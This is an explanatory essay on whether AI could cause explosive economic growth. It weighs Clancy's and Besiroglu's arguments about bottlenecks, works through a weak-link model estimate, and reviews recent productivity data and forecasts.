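Clancy and Besiroglu agreed to assume that AI could do most or all human tasks, and defined explosive growth as ten times the usual rate for at least a decade. For income per person, that is about 20 percent a year. Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

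Clancy did not claim that any one obstacle would be decisive. He expected many small ones to add up:

- Robots need raw materials, and they may have to learn some jobs as slowly as human apprentices do.
- Crops take time to grow, and researchers have to wait to see how a disease progresses.
- New drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need permits, and doctors and lawyers need licences.
- Some people prefer human teachers, performers and judges.
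- Advertisers or political parties might use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts.

He added that sectors where none of this applies may improve very quickly, but their products may then become so cheap that the sectors make up little of total output, as happened with farming.

Besiroglu replied that researchers could run many experiments at once. A company could launch a hundred rocket designs together instead of testing one a year, and simulations could replace some tests. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of testing and each round takes two years. Testing many designs at once might reduce it to three rounds, or six years instead of 20. But the project would still take at least the two years needed for one test, so parallel work speeds up research only to a point.

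Besiroglu thought that the potential profits would create strong pressure to change or avoid regulations. Clancy objected that this argument takes for granted the powerful AI whose effects they were debating. Neither had much evidence, and Besiroglu conceded that it was hard to be confident either way. He was more dismissive of claims that raw materials would limit growth. He thought a material is a serious limit only if the economy cannot do without it, nobody can find a substitute, and suppliers cannot increase production about tenfold.

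Besiroglu also argued that output could rise by a factor of 10 to 100 even if AI never learned to do a quarter of all tasks. We can check this with the weak-link model. Suppose people do every task at first, then machines do three-quarters of them in unlimited amounts and all the workers move to the remaining quarter. Output rises by a factor of $4^{1/(1-\sigma)}$, which is about 7 if $\sigma$ is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, and 16 if it is 0.5. A sevenfold increase is below Besiroglu's range but would still be enormous.

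Whether a sevenfold rise counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. It means growth of about 22 percent a year if it happens over a decade, but only 4 percent if it takes 50 years. Clancy's small obstacles could therefore prevent explosive growth by slowing the rise, even if people eventually overcame them all.

### Comparison with land and births

Some of these limits respond to investment much better than earlier ones did.

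| Limit on growth | Can investment relax it? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Land before industry | Only indirectly, through better farming, trade and coal | Over centuries |
| Number of workers after birth rates fell | Hardly, because parents decide how many children to have | By 3 or 4 percent a year at most |
| Tasks that machines cannot do | Yes, through research and new machines | About 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year since 1950 |
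| Experiments | Partly, by running more of them at once | No faster than the longest necessary test |
| Regulation | Not directly, because governments decide | From months to decades |
| Work that people want from other people | No | Only if preferences change |

Companies can pay engineers to automate a task, and they have the strongest reason to do so when that task is slowing everything else. This makes human tasks a less rigid limit on growth than land or births. But companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the past rate of automation may overstate how quickly they can automate the rest.

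Companies must also be able to afford the machines. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the adoption of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. A company has to pay to train a system before using it, and a large company can spread that cost over more work. In the model, 23 percent of American firms, employing 60 percent of workers, automate such tasks by 2035. This is rapid adoption for one technology, but most small firms would still have people do the work.

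The limits that investment cannot relax may therefore matter more as automation proceeds. Unlike a shortage of land, a legal barrier is something governments could remove overnight, but they could also keep the barrier for decades, however much companies spend on AI.

### What the statistics show so far

Evidence of faster growth in national statistics was still weak in 2026. Trammell and Korinek found no acceleration in data up to 2025. The economist Alex Imas initially wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he updates regularly, that AI's gains for individual workers and firms were not yet visible in national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026 because statisticians had revised the productivity data sharply upwards, and he now sees signs of an effect from AI. One revision is weak evidence, since later revisions could reverse it and productivity can rise for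 reasons unrelated to AI.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in data on employment, output or productivity, as they did with earlier technologies. Many forecasts of these effects are also small. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.7 points. The larger gain would be more than half of the average growth since 1950 and should become clear after several years, but a gain of 0.1 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

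Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation is easier to test. It starts in 2020 with income per person growing by 4.2 percent a year, about twice the usual American rate, so it does not match the economy so far. Their slow simulation is consistent with the data, but the data are also consistent with steady 2 percent growth and no effect from AI.
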